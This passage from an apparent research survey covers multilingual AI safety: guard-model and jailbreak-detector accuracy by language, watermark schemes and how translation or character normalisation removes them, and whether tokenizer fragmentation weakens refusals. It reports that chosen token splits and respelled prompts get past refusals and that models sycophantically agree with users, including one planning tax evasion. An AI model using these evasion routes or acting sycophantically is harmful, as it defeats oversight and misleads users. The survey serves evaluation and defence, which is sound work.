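| Guard model | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 76.9 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 53.9 | 49.9 | 48.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
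| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 77.7 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 74.9 |

Tokenization alone can't explain these drops. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 3 are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so they split Arabic the same way. NemoGuard loses 74 points between English and Arabic prompts, while Llama Guard 3 loses three, although its low English score leaves less room for a drop. On the PolyGuard answers, NemoGuard loses only 13 points with the same tokenizer.

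Scores can drop sharply even when the script stays the same. WildGuard scores 41.5 on Indonesian, which uses Latin letters. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, because Qwen3Guard also scores lowest on Indonesian, even though it was trained on about as much Indonesian as Russian data.

The choice of threshold also matters more outside English. When Qwen3Guard Gen switches from strict to loose mode, its score on RTP-LX falls from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. It evidently labels many more harmful prompts as controversial in Arabic than in English. A developer who chose loose mode after testing only in English would lose much more protection in Arabic than expected.

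*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) replaces the two modes with a continuous threshold. The guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and a softmax over the two tokens' logits gives the probability that the text is unsafe. Developers can change the threshold with each request, so they could set it separately for each language.

### Detectors that compare meaning

Commercial and open guard models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. Jiang and colleagues changed the training data but kept the same tokenizer and the same encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. Their training method moves the vectors of adversarial prompts closer together, regardless of language, and away from those of harmless prompts. They tested it on 60 prompts in each of 11 languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Swahili.

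With English training data alone, the detector found only 10.6% of the adversarial prompts, so its F1 score was 19.1. Adding translations into the other ten languages raised the score to 98.5. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder gave 63.5 with English data and 96.8 with the translations. Training data therefore accounts for most of the failure in this experiment, even though the tokenizer still split the languages unevenly.

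Jiang and colleagues also filtered the translations for quality. Unfiltered translations gave a score of 96.7, and filtered ones gave an average of only 97.3 over five runs, so the benefit of filtering is uncertain.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it. The average score was 97.1. Burmese was lowest at 87.7, where the detector found 25 of 30 adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. They suggest that Burmese differs too much from the other languages in grammar and word structure. Many tokenizers also split Burmese into very small pieces, which could also explain the low score, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

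Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, use no extra training. They compare each new prompt with a fixed list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. A multilingual encoder turns every prompt into a vector, and the score is the highest cosine similarity to any vector on the list. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts the detector found when it could flag at most 1% of harmless ones:

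| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly templated attacks | 91.9 | 82.9–85.3 | 80.1–87.7 | 78.5–82.3 |
| Varied unsafe prompts | 3.3 | 5.2–5.8 | 4.5–5.3 | 6.1–6.4 |

The ranges cover two translation programs. Translation moderately reduces detection of templated attacks. The detector fails on the varied prompts even in English, so language isn't the main problem there.

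A shared threshold may still give different results in different languages. In one test with the full list, the detector flagged 80% of harmless English prompts and 29% to 46% of harmless Arabic ones. It also found fewer unsafe prompts in Arabic, probably because translated prompts are less similar to the English list.

These encoders still split text into tokens before computing a vector, so fragmentation can affect them. But they classify the whole prompt at once, so no result depends on a single token that ends partway through a letter.

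### Two defences in ten languages

Atil and colleagues tested their self-checking prompt and their classifier on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to 200 plain harmful requests, before and after adding the prompt:

| Language | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13.5 → 6.5 | 11.5 → 27.5 |
| German | 14.0 → 1.5 | 17.0 → 28.0 |
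| Chinese | 12.5 → 11.0 | 12.0 → 16.5 |
| Arabic | 13.5 → 4.5 | 15.5 → 11.0 |
| Korean | 24.0 → 18.0 | 20.0 → 11.0 |
| Bengali | 38.0 → 29.5 | 44.5 → 36.0 |
| Swahili | 33.0 → 17.0 | 17.0 → 3.0 |
| Telugu | 49.5 → 34.5 | 47.5 → 36.0 |

The prompt reduced unsafe answers to at most 0.5% in every language with GPT-4o, but it made Qwen2.5 7B's answers in English, German and Chinese less safe, possibly because the small model follows instructions less reliably. Across all models, the languages with the most unsafe answers before the defence tended to have the most afterwards, with a correlation of 0.88. Unusable answers didn't count as unsafe, so some of the improvement may come from answers that made no sense.

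The classifier reads the sentence vector of a complete answer. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain harmful requests. Its best F1 score was 89 on other answers from the same model but 68 on answers from the other five models, where almost half of its flags were wrong. On answers to two kinds of adversarial prompt that were not in its training data, its best scores were 87 and 89. Adding the user's question to the input improved the results with all three encoders. The languages with the highest and lowest scores differed between encoders. For one kind of adversarial prompt, the classifier worked better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in languages with more training data.

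## Watermarks written into token choices

A watermark lets someone check whether a particular model wrote a text, unlike a filter, which classifies text as harmful or not. The best-known kind of watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of tokens, which readers don't notice but a program with the right key can find.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a design that many later schemes build on. At each step, a program uses the previous token and a key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, for example a quarter. The program adds a bias δ, often 2, to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual.

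The bias works only where several tokens are plausible. If all tokens are equally likely, a bias of 2 raises the chance of a green token from 25% to 71%. If a single red token has a probability of 0.99, the bias lowers it only to about 0.97. For instance, after "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", whether that token is green or red.

The detector needs the key and the tokenizer but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. If g of T tokens are green, then

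z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With γ = 0.25, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If it contains 80, z is about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. In their English test, with γ = 0.5, 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts passed the threshold. Most of the misses were predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorized.

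### Forced tokens dilute the signal

A token that merely completes a letter carries little of the watermark, because the model had hardly any choice. The formula counts it anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that the same content takes 200 tokens in English and 600 in a script that the tokenizer splits into bytes, and that 400 of the 600 are forced continuations of characters, which are green only by chance. The 200 free choices yield 80 green tokens, as in English, and the forced ones yield another 100.

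| | English | Same content, finely split | First 200 tokens of the finely split text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Free choices | 200 | 200 | 67 |
| Green tokens | 80 | 180 | 60 |
| Expected by chance | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| z | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The finely split text falls below the threshold. Because z grows with the square root of the length, it reaches 4 after about 133 tokens of the English text and about 1,200 tokens of the finely split text, which hold three times as much content.

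*TextSeal* (2026), which presents a watermark that works through sampling instead of a green list, measured a similar dilution. It placed 400 watermarked tokens inside ordinary Wikipedia text, and a test over the whole document stopped finding the watermark once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Searching for the marked passage solved the problem, but this wouldn't help with forced bytes, which are scattered through every word. The method also weights each token by how uncertain a small language model was at that position, which is more promising for forced bytes because they should count for little. On English text, this weighting improved the median p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·².

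Byte tokens also repeat too often. The same pair of neighbouring tokens always gets the same colour, so a human text that keeps repeating one green pair could pass the threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. But Khmer letters spelled in bytes can form only 194 different pairs, so the detector could count at most 194 tokens in a Khmer text of any length, apart from spaces and punctuation. Seeding the split with several previous tokens would raise this limit.

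### Detection rates by language

No one appears to have compared z for the same content in scripts that tokenizers split into bytes. The closest evidence is in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), which tested six watermarks on three open models in 11 languages and four scripts. Each text had at most 200 tokens, and all languages shared one detection threshold, set to allow 1% false positives.

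When untuned models continued a given sentence, the detector for the original green-list method found an average of 97% to 99% of watermarked texts, depending on the model, and at least 88% in every language. When chat models answered questions from native speakers, the averages fell to between 39% and 69%, and the lowest rate for any language was 22%. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, did better on the same questions, averaging 60% to 94%.

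The first result is informative because its 200-token limit matches the last column of the table above. If two thirds of the Hindi or Arabic tokens had been forced, the detector would probably have missed many more of these short texts. The illustration is therefore likely too pessimistic for the languages in the audit, which did not include Thai, Khmer, Burmese or Amharic.

Nemecek and colleagues also looked for properties that predict detection. For the original green-list method, the best predictor in the continuation test was how reliably the model kept to the requested language. The number of tokens per sentence was the best predictor for only one of the six watermarks, which doesn't use a green list. But the number of tokens helped predict the loss of text quality with green-list methods, since the watermark has more opportunities to change a sentence with more tokens.

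Some apparent detection failures came from using one threshold for all languages. With a fixed green list and this shared threshold, the detector found none of the watermarked texts from Gemma 3 4B in any language. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised the average detection rate to 80%. The shared threshold was too high mainly because unwatermarked text in the wrong language had raised it from 4.5 to 14.1.

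*TextSeal* reports detection rates for short answers in five languages, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Language | Average answer length (tokens) | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 161 | 83.3 |
| Chinese | 144 | 79.5 |
| Hindi | 166 | 59.0 |
| English | 124 | 53.6 |
| Japanese | 181 | 51.0 |

English has the second-lowest rate, so non-Latin scripts don't always do worse, though the comparison is less exact because the English questions came from a different dataset. The paper attributes the Japanese result to the more predictable text of Chinese and Japanese scripts, but this explanation doesn't fit the high rate for Chinese.

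Developers have little reason to look for such differences. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) found that the three main benchmarks for text watermarks use only English. The EU's AI Act and China's labelling rules require AI-generated content to be marked in some form, but neither requires developers to test detection by language.

### Why translation removes the mark

Translation replaces every token. If " school" was green in the English text, its French translation gets an unrelated colour, and the tokens before it, which determine the split, have changed too. The share of green tokens therefore returns to about γ.

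He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, translated watermarked English answers from two models into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. With the original green-list method, the watermark's strength changed by 85% to 98% on average. It survived no better in French and German, which are closer to English, than in Chinese and Japanese.

A green token stays green after translation only if the word and its translation are on the same list and the split is the same after equivalent preceding text. An earlier method, SIR, addressed the second condition by computing the biases from the meaning of the preceding text, using a small neural network that gives similar biases after similar passages. To make this work across languages too, He and colleagues used a multilingual model to represent the meaning.

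Their own method, X-SIR, adds the first condition through semantic clustering:

1. Treat every token in the vocabulary as a point.
2. Go through a bilingual dictionary and draw a line between a word and its translation if both are single tokens.
3. Put all points that are connected, directly or through others, into one cluster.
4. Give every token in a cluster the same bias.

"House", French *maison* and Spanish *casa* would then all be green or all be red. X-SIR made detection much more reliable than SIR did for translations into Chinese and Japanese. It helped less for German and French, which the model's vocabulary covered less well.

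The second step fails for any word that takes several tokens. If a tokenizer splits विद्यालय ("school"), the dictionary entry matches no token, and the pieces of the word stay outside every cluster. He et al. warned that X-SIR might work less well with tokenizers that split text more finely.

### Too few whole-word tokens

Mohamed and Gubri tested this on a larger scale in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They extended the clusters to 17 languages, had three open models write watermarked English texts, and translated the texts with Google Translate. They also built X-KGW, which combines the clusters with the original green list.

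The table shows the percentage of translated texts that the detector flagged as watermarked at a false positive rate of 1%. The model was Aya-23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The last column is for STEAM, which comes from the same paper and translates the text back before testing it. The resource levels are based on the available dictionaries, not on training data.

| Language | Resource level | Original green list | X-SIR | X-KGW | STEAM |
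|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | High | 22.4 | 14.9 | 28.0 | 58.2 |
| Dutch | Medium | 29.0 | 21.3 | 33.2 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | Medium | 12.0 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 64.4 |
| Japanese | Medium | 11.4 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 49.8 |
| Hebrew | Low | 17.2 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 57.8 |
| Bengali | Low | 6.8 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 60.4 |
| Tamil | Low | 8.2 | 4.9 | 17.2 | 50.4 |

X-SIR detected an average of 15.8% of the texts in high-resource languages, 12.6% in medium-resource ones and 10.9% in low-resource ones. It did worse than the original green list in all 17 languages, but the comparison isn't quite fair because X-SIR used a bias of 1 and the green list used a bias of 2.

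Mohamed and Gubri trace the decline to the vocabulary. In low-resource languages, few dictionary words are single tokens, as few as 0.13% in Hebrew. They measure how well each method separates watermarked from unwatermarked texts by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all three models, languages with more whole-word tokens tended to have a higher AUC.

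The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's results only partly support it. Detection with the original green list, which has no clusters, also fell from an average of 22.6% in high-resource languages to 15.2% in low-resource ones. The clusters in X-KGW added 8.5 percentage points in the high-resource group and 7.2 in the low-resource group. If missing whole-word tokens were the main cause of the decline, the gain should have been much smaller in the low-resource group.

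Individual languages don't always follow the pattern either. Hebrew has the fewest whole-word tokens, but X-SIR's AUC with Aya was higher for Hebrew (0.725) than for Japanese (0.679). With Llama 3.2 1B, X-SIR had its highest AUCs in Bengali (0.825) and Tamil (0.749). Clustering also made little difference in better-supported languages. In a separate test with English, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, adding a language to the clusters raised its AUC by an average of about 0.01 with Aya and lowered it by about 0.03 with Llama.

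### Detection through back-translation

STEAM changes only the watermark detector. If someone has translated a watermarked English text into Tamil, translating it back into English restores many of the original words, and some of the green tokens with them.

The original language is unknown, so STEAM searches among 133 candidates. It translates the text into three randomly chosen languages and calculates z for each translation. A statistical model then predicts which other languages are likely to give a high z, based on similarities in grammar and sound. STEAM tests up to 17 more languages and keeps the highest z.

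Picking the highest score is risky if some languages score high without a watermark. With Llama 3's tokenizer, one token that holds part of a character made up 21.5% of the tokens in the Tamil texts. If that token were on a fixed green list with γ = 0.25, a human-written Tamil text of 600 tokens would contain about 247 green tokens, and z would be about 9. If the token were red, z would be about −3. STEAM therefore replaces γ with the share of green tokens it measures in 500 human-written texts in each language.

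With Aya, STEAM raised the AUC to between 0.967 and 0.982 in all 17 languages and detected 46% to 66% of the texts. It raised the AUC by an average of 0.23 and the detection rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with the two clustering methods. The gap between resource levels almost disappeared. Using a different translation program from the one that produced the text made little difference.

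The method still missed about a third to a half of the translated texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After a second translation, it detected only 16% to 40%. It also detected a smaller share of long texts than short ones, although a watermark should be easier to find in a longer text. In French, for example, it detected 88% of the shortest third and 32% of the longest. Mohamed and Gubri don't explain this, but it may be because a small error in the expected green share affects z more as the text gets longer.

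Twenty translations per text are free with Google Translate and cost $0.06 to $0.22 with the language models in the paper's cost comparison. STEAM needs a translation program that supports the language, and it isn't designed to detect paraphrased text.

In the main tests, the models wrote the watermarked text in English, so STEAM could translate it back into a language with many whole-word tokens. If a model wrote the original in Khmer, translating back into Khmer would at best restore a watermark that forced tokens had already weakened.

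### Watermarks that leave the logits alone

*SAEMark* (NeurIPS 2025) embeds a message without changing the logits. It samples several pieces of text and keeps those whose internal features, as measured by a separate neural network, match a pattern that encodes the message. This also works with models available only through an API. The experiments covered English, Chinese and program code, so they don't show how the method handles scripts that tokenizers split into many small tokens.

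Other watermarks change the finished text without using a tokenizer, either by replacing letters with lookalikes, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", or by inserting invisible characters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many hidden bits such changes can carry in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. A character with k interchangeable forms carries log₂ k bits, so a character with four forms carries two bits. English can carry 7.09 bits per character and Khmer only 2.14.

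Script accounted for 96% of the variation. Unicode contains many lookalikes and variant forms for Latin letters but few for most South and Southeast Asian scripts. Resource level made no detectable difference among the 11 languages in Latin script.

Copying and pasting can widen the gap, because some programs remove invisible characters. With those characters removed, a detector needed about two characters of English or Persian to find the watermark, but 93 of Lao. These figures are a best case, since the detector could also compare the text with the original. A program that converts all lookalikes to a standard form and deletes invisible characters erases the watermark in every language.

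## Whether fragmentation or scarce training data weakens safety

Tokenizers split Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Amharic text into many short tokens, and developers have little text in these languages to train on. Either problem could explain why a model refuses fewer harmful requests in them than in English.

If fragmentation is the cause of weaker safety, the model detects harm less reliably when a harmful word is split into several small tokens, so its safety training has less effect. If scarce data is the cause, the model was trained on too little text in the language, or too few refusals in it, and would fail even if every word were one token. Developers need to know the cause because changing the vocabulary requires retraining much of the model, while adding safety examples requires only more fine-tuning.

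Fragmentation and scarce training data are hard to separate as causes because a language with little text also gets few BPE merges, so its words stay split into many tokens. Fragmentation also makes data scarcer, because developers often set a training budget in tokens, and finely split text holds less content per token.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of African languages, illustrates the problem. It notes that severe fragmentation, particularly in Amharic, could distort its measurements, but the models it examined also had no specific safety training in African languages.

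Fragmentation and scarce training data only partly overlap. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) measured fragmentation in 111 languages with Qwen3's tokenizer. Languages with fewer resources tended to be more fragmented, but script was a stronger predictor. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, were far more fragmented than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't support. Comparing such languages could help separate the two causes. The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adds another possible cause: very different languages compete for a model's limited capacity, and training on one can make the model worse at another.

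### Exam scores and token counts

The simplest evidence is a correlation between fertility, the average number of tokens per word, and accuracy. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in five school and university subjects, in 16 African languages. For each subject and each of the ten models with a public tokenizer, they fitted a straight line predicting accuracy from fertility. All 50 lines sloped downwards. The slope was statistically significant for 24 of them, and for 12 after correction for multiple tests. The steepest was for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 18.5 percentage points.

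Lundin and colleagues state that fertility is confounded with the amount of training data and that they don't separate the two. However, one comparison in their results keeps the tokenizer fixed. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, so both split text the same way. V3 averaged 54.0% in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1%. Additional training therefore narrowed the gap to English by about a third, from 34.4 to 22.9 points.

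The effect of fragmentation may depend on how much data a language has. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how tokenizers split dates. On time zone questions, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.74 in Hausa and −0.54 in Arabic, but only −0.15 in English, −0.13 in Chinese and −0.01 in German. A model trained on plenty of text in a language can apparently reassemble the pieces of a split date. Neither of these studies measured safety.

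### Sycophancy in 38 languages

The largest study to link fertility with a safety problem concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in each language, or 188,100 items per model and about 1.1 million in all.

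The models did not write answers. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one response that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. In one example, a user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to confirm that taxation is theft. The program scored each response by its average log probability per token:

S = (1/N) · Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens in the response. If the agreeing response scored higher, the item counted as sycophantic.

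Shah and colleagues sorted the languages into three groups. The least covered group, which they call zero-shot, contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, languages that are almost absent from ordinary instruction training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic items:

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
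| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The topic made little difference. Mistral's rate rose by 28.8 percentage points between the high-resource and the least covered languages on dangerous topics such as illegal activities, and by 29.0 points on neutral ones such as technology.

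A model that chose at random would score 50%, so rates of 55% to 57% could mean that a model can't tell the two responses apart rather than that it prefers agreeing. This can't be the whole explanation, because several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

### Does fertility cause the sycophancy?

In Mistral and Qwen, languages with higher fertility had higher sycophancy rates. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M didn't show this pattern and were about as safe in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers that handle Indian scripts well. They describe the result as causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary coverage, because Mistral and Qwen became much more sycophantic in the least covered languages.

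Shah and colleagues did not change any model's tokenizer, so their study can't show that fragmentation itself weakens safety. They acknowledge that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M also had more training data in the languages where they did well, and elsewhere in the paper they call training data coverage the decisive variable.

The fertility measure is also unsuitable for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five least covered languages. It counts tokens per space-separated word, but these languages don't put spaces between words, so it mostly reflects clause length. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have the same problem, but they belong to the high-resource group, where inflated fertility would weaken the correlation. The net effect on the result is unknown.

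The sycophancy score depends on tokenization as well. Dividing by the number of tokens favours a response with many predictable pieces. In the following invented example, the model assigns each response the same total log probability under two tokenizers, and only the number of tokens changes:

| Response | Total log probability | Tokenizer A: tokens | A: average | Tokenizer B: tokens | B: average |
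|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | −20 | 10 | −2.0 | 20 | −1.0 |
| Disagrees | −24 | 10 | −2.4 | 30 | −0.8 |

The item counts as sycophantic with tokenizer A but not with tokenizer B. If a tokenizer lengthens both responses by the same factor, their order stays the same. The distortion arises only when it splits one response more finely than the other, and it could shift the result toward or away from sycophancy. Still, a study of whether tokenization affects safety needs a safety measure that tokenization can't change.

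Shah and colleagues also predicted each language's sycophancy rate from its resource group, then added language family and script as predictors. The share of variance explained rose for every language model, for example from 67.2% to 87.5% for Mistral. Much of this increase would occur with any data, because 13 of the 38 languages are the only one in their script. The regression has a separate term for each of these languages and can fit it exactly. The positive effect of Khmer script is the part of the Khmer result that the other terms don't explain.

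One script effect doesn't fit the fragmentation explanation well. Devanagari was associated with lower sycophancy, although some tokenizers, such as Qwen3's, split it into many small tokens.

A correlation is more informative when the analysis includes a measure of training data. Yoo and colleagues included each language's share of web text in their regression on the Assistant direction, and fertility still predicted one of two properties.

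### Unknown tokens in Indian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, reached the opposite conclusion about script coverage. They wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages, and gave them to ten models. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. On average, the answers to 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages.

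That figure is less extreme than it sounds. If each of the other 11 translations independently matched the first one's label 83% of the time, all 12 would agree in about 13% of cases. Some disagreements also come from the judge, whose agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

To check whether tokenization could explain the differences, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 prompts through the multilingual tokenizers of IndicBERT and XLM-R and found no unknown tokens. They concluded that gaps in script coverage did not cause the differences. But IndicBERT and XLM-R are older models that weren't among the ten tested, and their tokenizers used only 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word, far fewer than several of the tested models use.

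An unknown-token rate also doesn't measure fragmentation. A byte-level tokenizer can encode any text, so its rate is zero even if it splits every letter into three tokens. A zero rate therefore rules out unreadable characters as the cause of weaker safety, but fragmentation remains a possible cause.

The results by language also can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training data. Odia accounts for five of the ten highest rates of ambiguous answers, including 53.8% for Qwen1.5 7B and 35.4% for Llama 3.3. It is one of the most finely split languages in the set and probably also one of those with the least training text.

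### The same text, split differently

A better test changes only the token boundaries. Researchers can give a model a noncanonical tokenization of a string and see whether its answers get worse, while the model, its training data and the language stay the same.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this in English with 20 benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. With one token per character, the three models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. Some tasks became easier. Llama's accuracy when adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from the right, as people do when writing large numbers.

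This robustness comes from instruction training. Base models, which have not had this training, responded to character-by-character prompts with garbled, misspelled text, although they sometimes interpreted the question correctly. Zheng and colleagues think a model processes the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. A base model continues in the same style, whereas instruction training teaches a model to answer fluently however the question is written.

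*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages with six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Random splits reduced average performance by 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Using one token per character reduced it by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Llama's loss with random splits was about twice what Zheng and colleagues had found in English, though the benchmarks and the sampling method also differed.

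Unusual splits are normally longer, which could be a problem in itself. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a test of school science questions with splits at most 5% longer than the normal ones. These are some of the accuracies:

| Language | Normal split (%) | Different split of similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 |
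| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |

Moving the boundaries thus does harm even when the number of tokens barely changes, though it does hardly any in English, Chinese or French. Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more fragmentation under the normal tokenizer were more sensitive. Within four languages, they also compared questions that the tokenizer splits more finely with questions it splits less finely. The association between fragmentation and sensitivity was strong in English and Chinese but weak in Basque and Italian, so it doesn't simply grow as data becomes scarcer.

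### Unfamiliar splits and fine splits

Random splitting makes tokens both smaller and unfamiliar to the model. An ordinary Tamil prompt uses the normal tokenization, which may break the text into very small pieces but is the one the model saw throughout its training. The experiment could therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary fragmentation.

The languages that Ghosh and Jyothi left out of their main analysis help here. They excluded Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu because Qwen3's normal tokenization of them is already almost one token per character. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations with Qwen3, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3. For seven of the nine languages, the researchers give science accuracies separately, and their averages are:

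| Model | Normal split (%) | Random split (%) | One token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 40.9 |

Gemma does better than Qwen when it uses its own tokenizer, but Qwen does better when both models read single characters, presumably because it learned these languages in nearly that form. A model can evidently adapt to fine splits if it trains on them. Qwen might still have done better with larger tokens, but we can't tell from this comparison because the two models also differ in size and training data.

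Robustness may also depend on training data. If it comes from instruction training and most instruction data is in English, a model would have had less practice ignoring odd spellings in Hungarian or Hindi. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they don't isolate what causes the differences between languages.

They also tried a remedy. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, presenting each question up to 30 times with different splits:

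| Training | Normal split (%) | Random split (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 8.5 |
| 30 copies with the normal split | 81.2 | 73.7 | 9.4 |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8 | 74.8 | 8.6 |

Accuracy rose in all the languages, although the training was only in English. But the relative drop did not change, and most of the improvement also appeared when every training copy was tokenized normally. The paper calls the method an effective mitigation, but it improved accuracy without reducing the sensitivity to token boundaries.

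None of these benchmarks measures safety, and a model could understand a badly split request without recognizing it as harmful. Ghosh and Jyothi cite an English study in which deliberately chosen splits of harmful requests weakened refusals without changing the text, so token boundaries can affect safety. But chosen splits are a worst case, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a language's ordinary tokenization. Researchers have also found that models can understand phonetically respelled prompts in mixed Hindi and English and still fail to apply their safety training. The researchers attribute this failure to the splitting of important words, but respelling changes the text as well as the tokens.

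### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers avoids the problem of unfamiliar splits, because each model learns its own tokenization from the start. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The models had the same architecture and starting values, and were trained on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text.

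Native speakers altered simple questions in realistic ways, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard. These changes hurt performance more in the other languages than in English. Yet one of the most robust models used the tokenizer of ByT5, which splits text as finely as possible, with one token per byte. So fragmentation throughout training doesn't necessarily make a model fragile. It may even help with misspelled text, because one wrong letter changes only a few tokens.

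This result is more impressive because the byte model was trained on less text. Every model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 GB of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 GB with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues chose equal token budgets because equal amounts of text would have meant different numbers of training steps. As a check, they repeated the comparison for four models with equal amounts of text.

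von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, asked a question closer to safety: does a fairer tokenizer help a model to use in one language what it learned in another? Developers rely on this whenever they train refusals mostly in English. The team trained 39 models with one billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese, or on English together with one of the others. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, but some divided them among 419 languages and others among 20, five or two.

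The fairer tokenizers made the model's internal representations of different languages more similar. The researchers measured how often the sentence with the closest representation was the true translation. This share rose substantially in the early and middle layers, while in later layers it was high with every tokenizer.

They also tested whether two languages store a fact in the same place. They switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in one language and measured how much less likely the correct answer became in the other. If d is the damage, and b is the damage from switching off neurons for an unrelated fact, the transfer rate is

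(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

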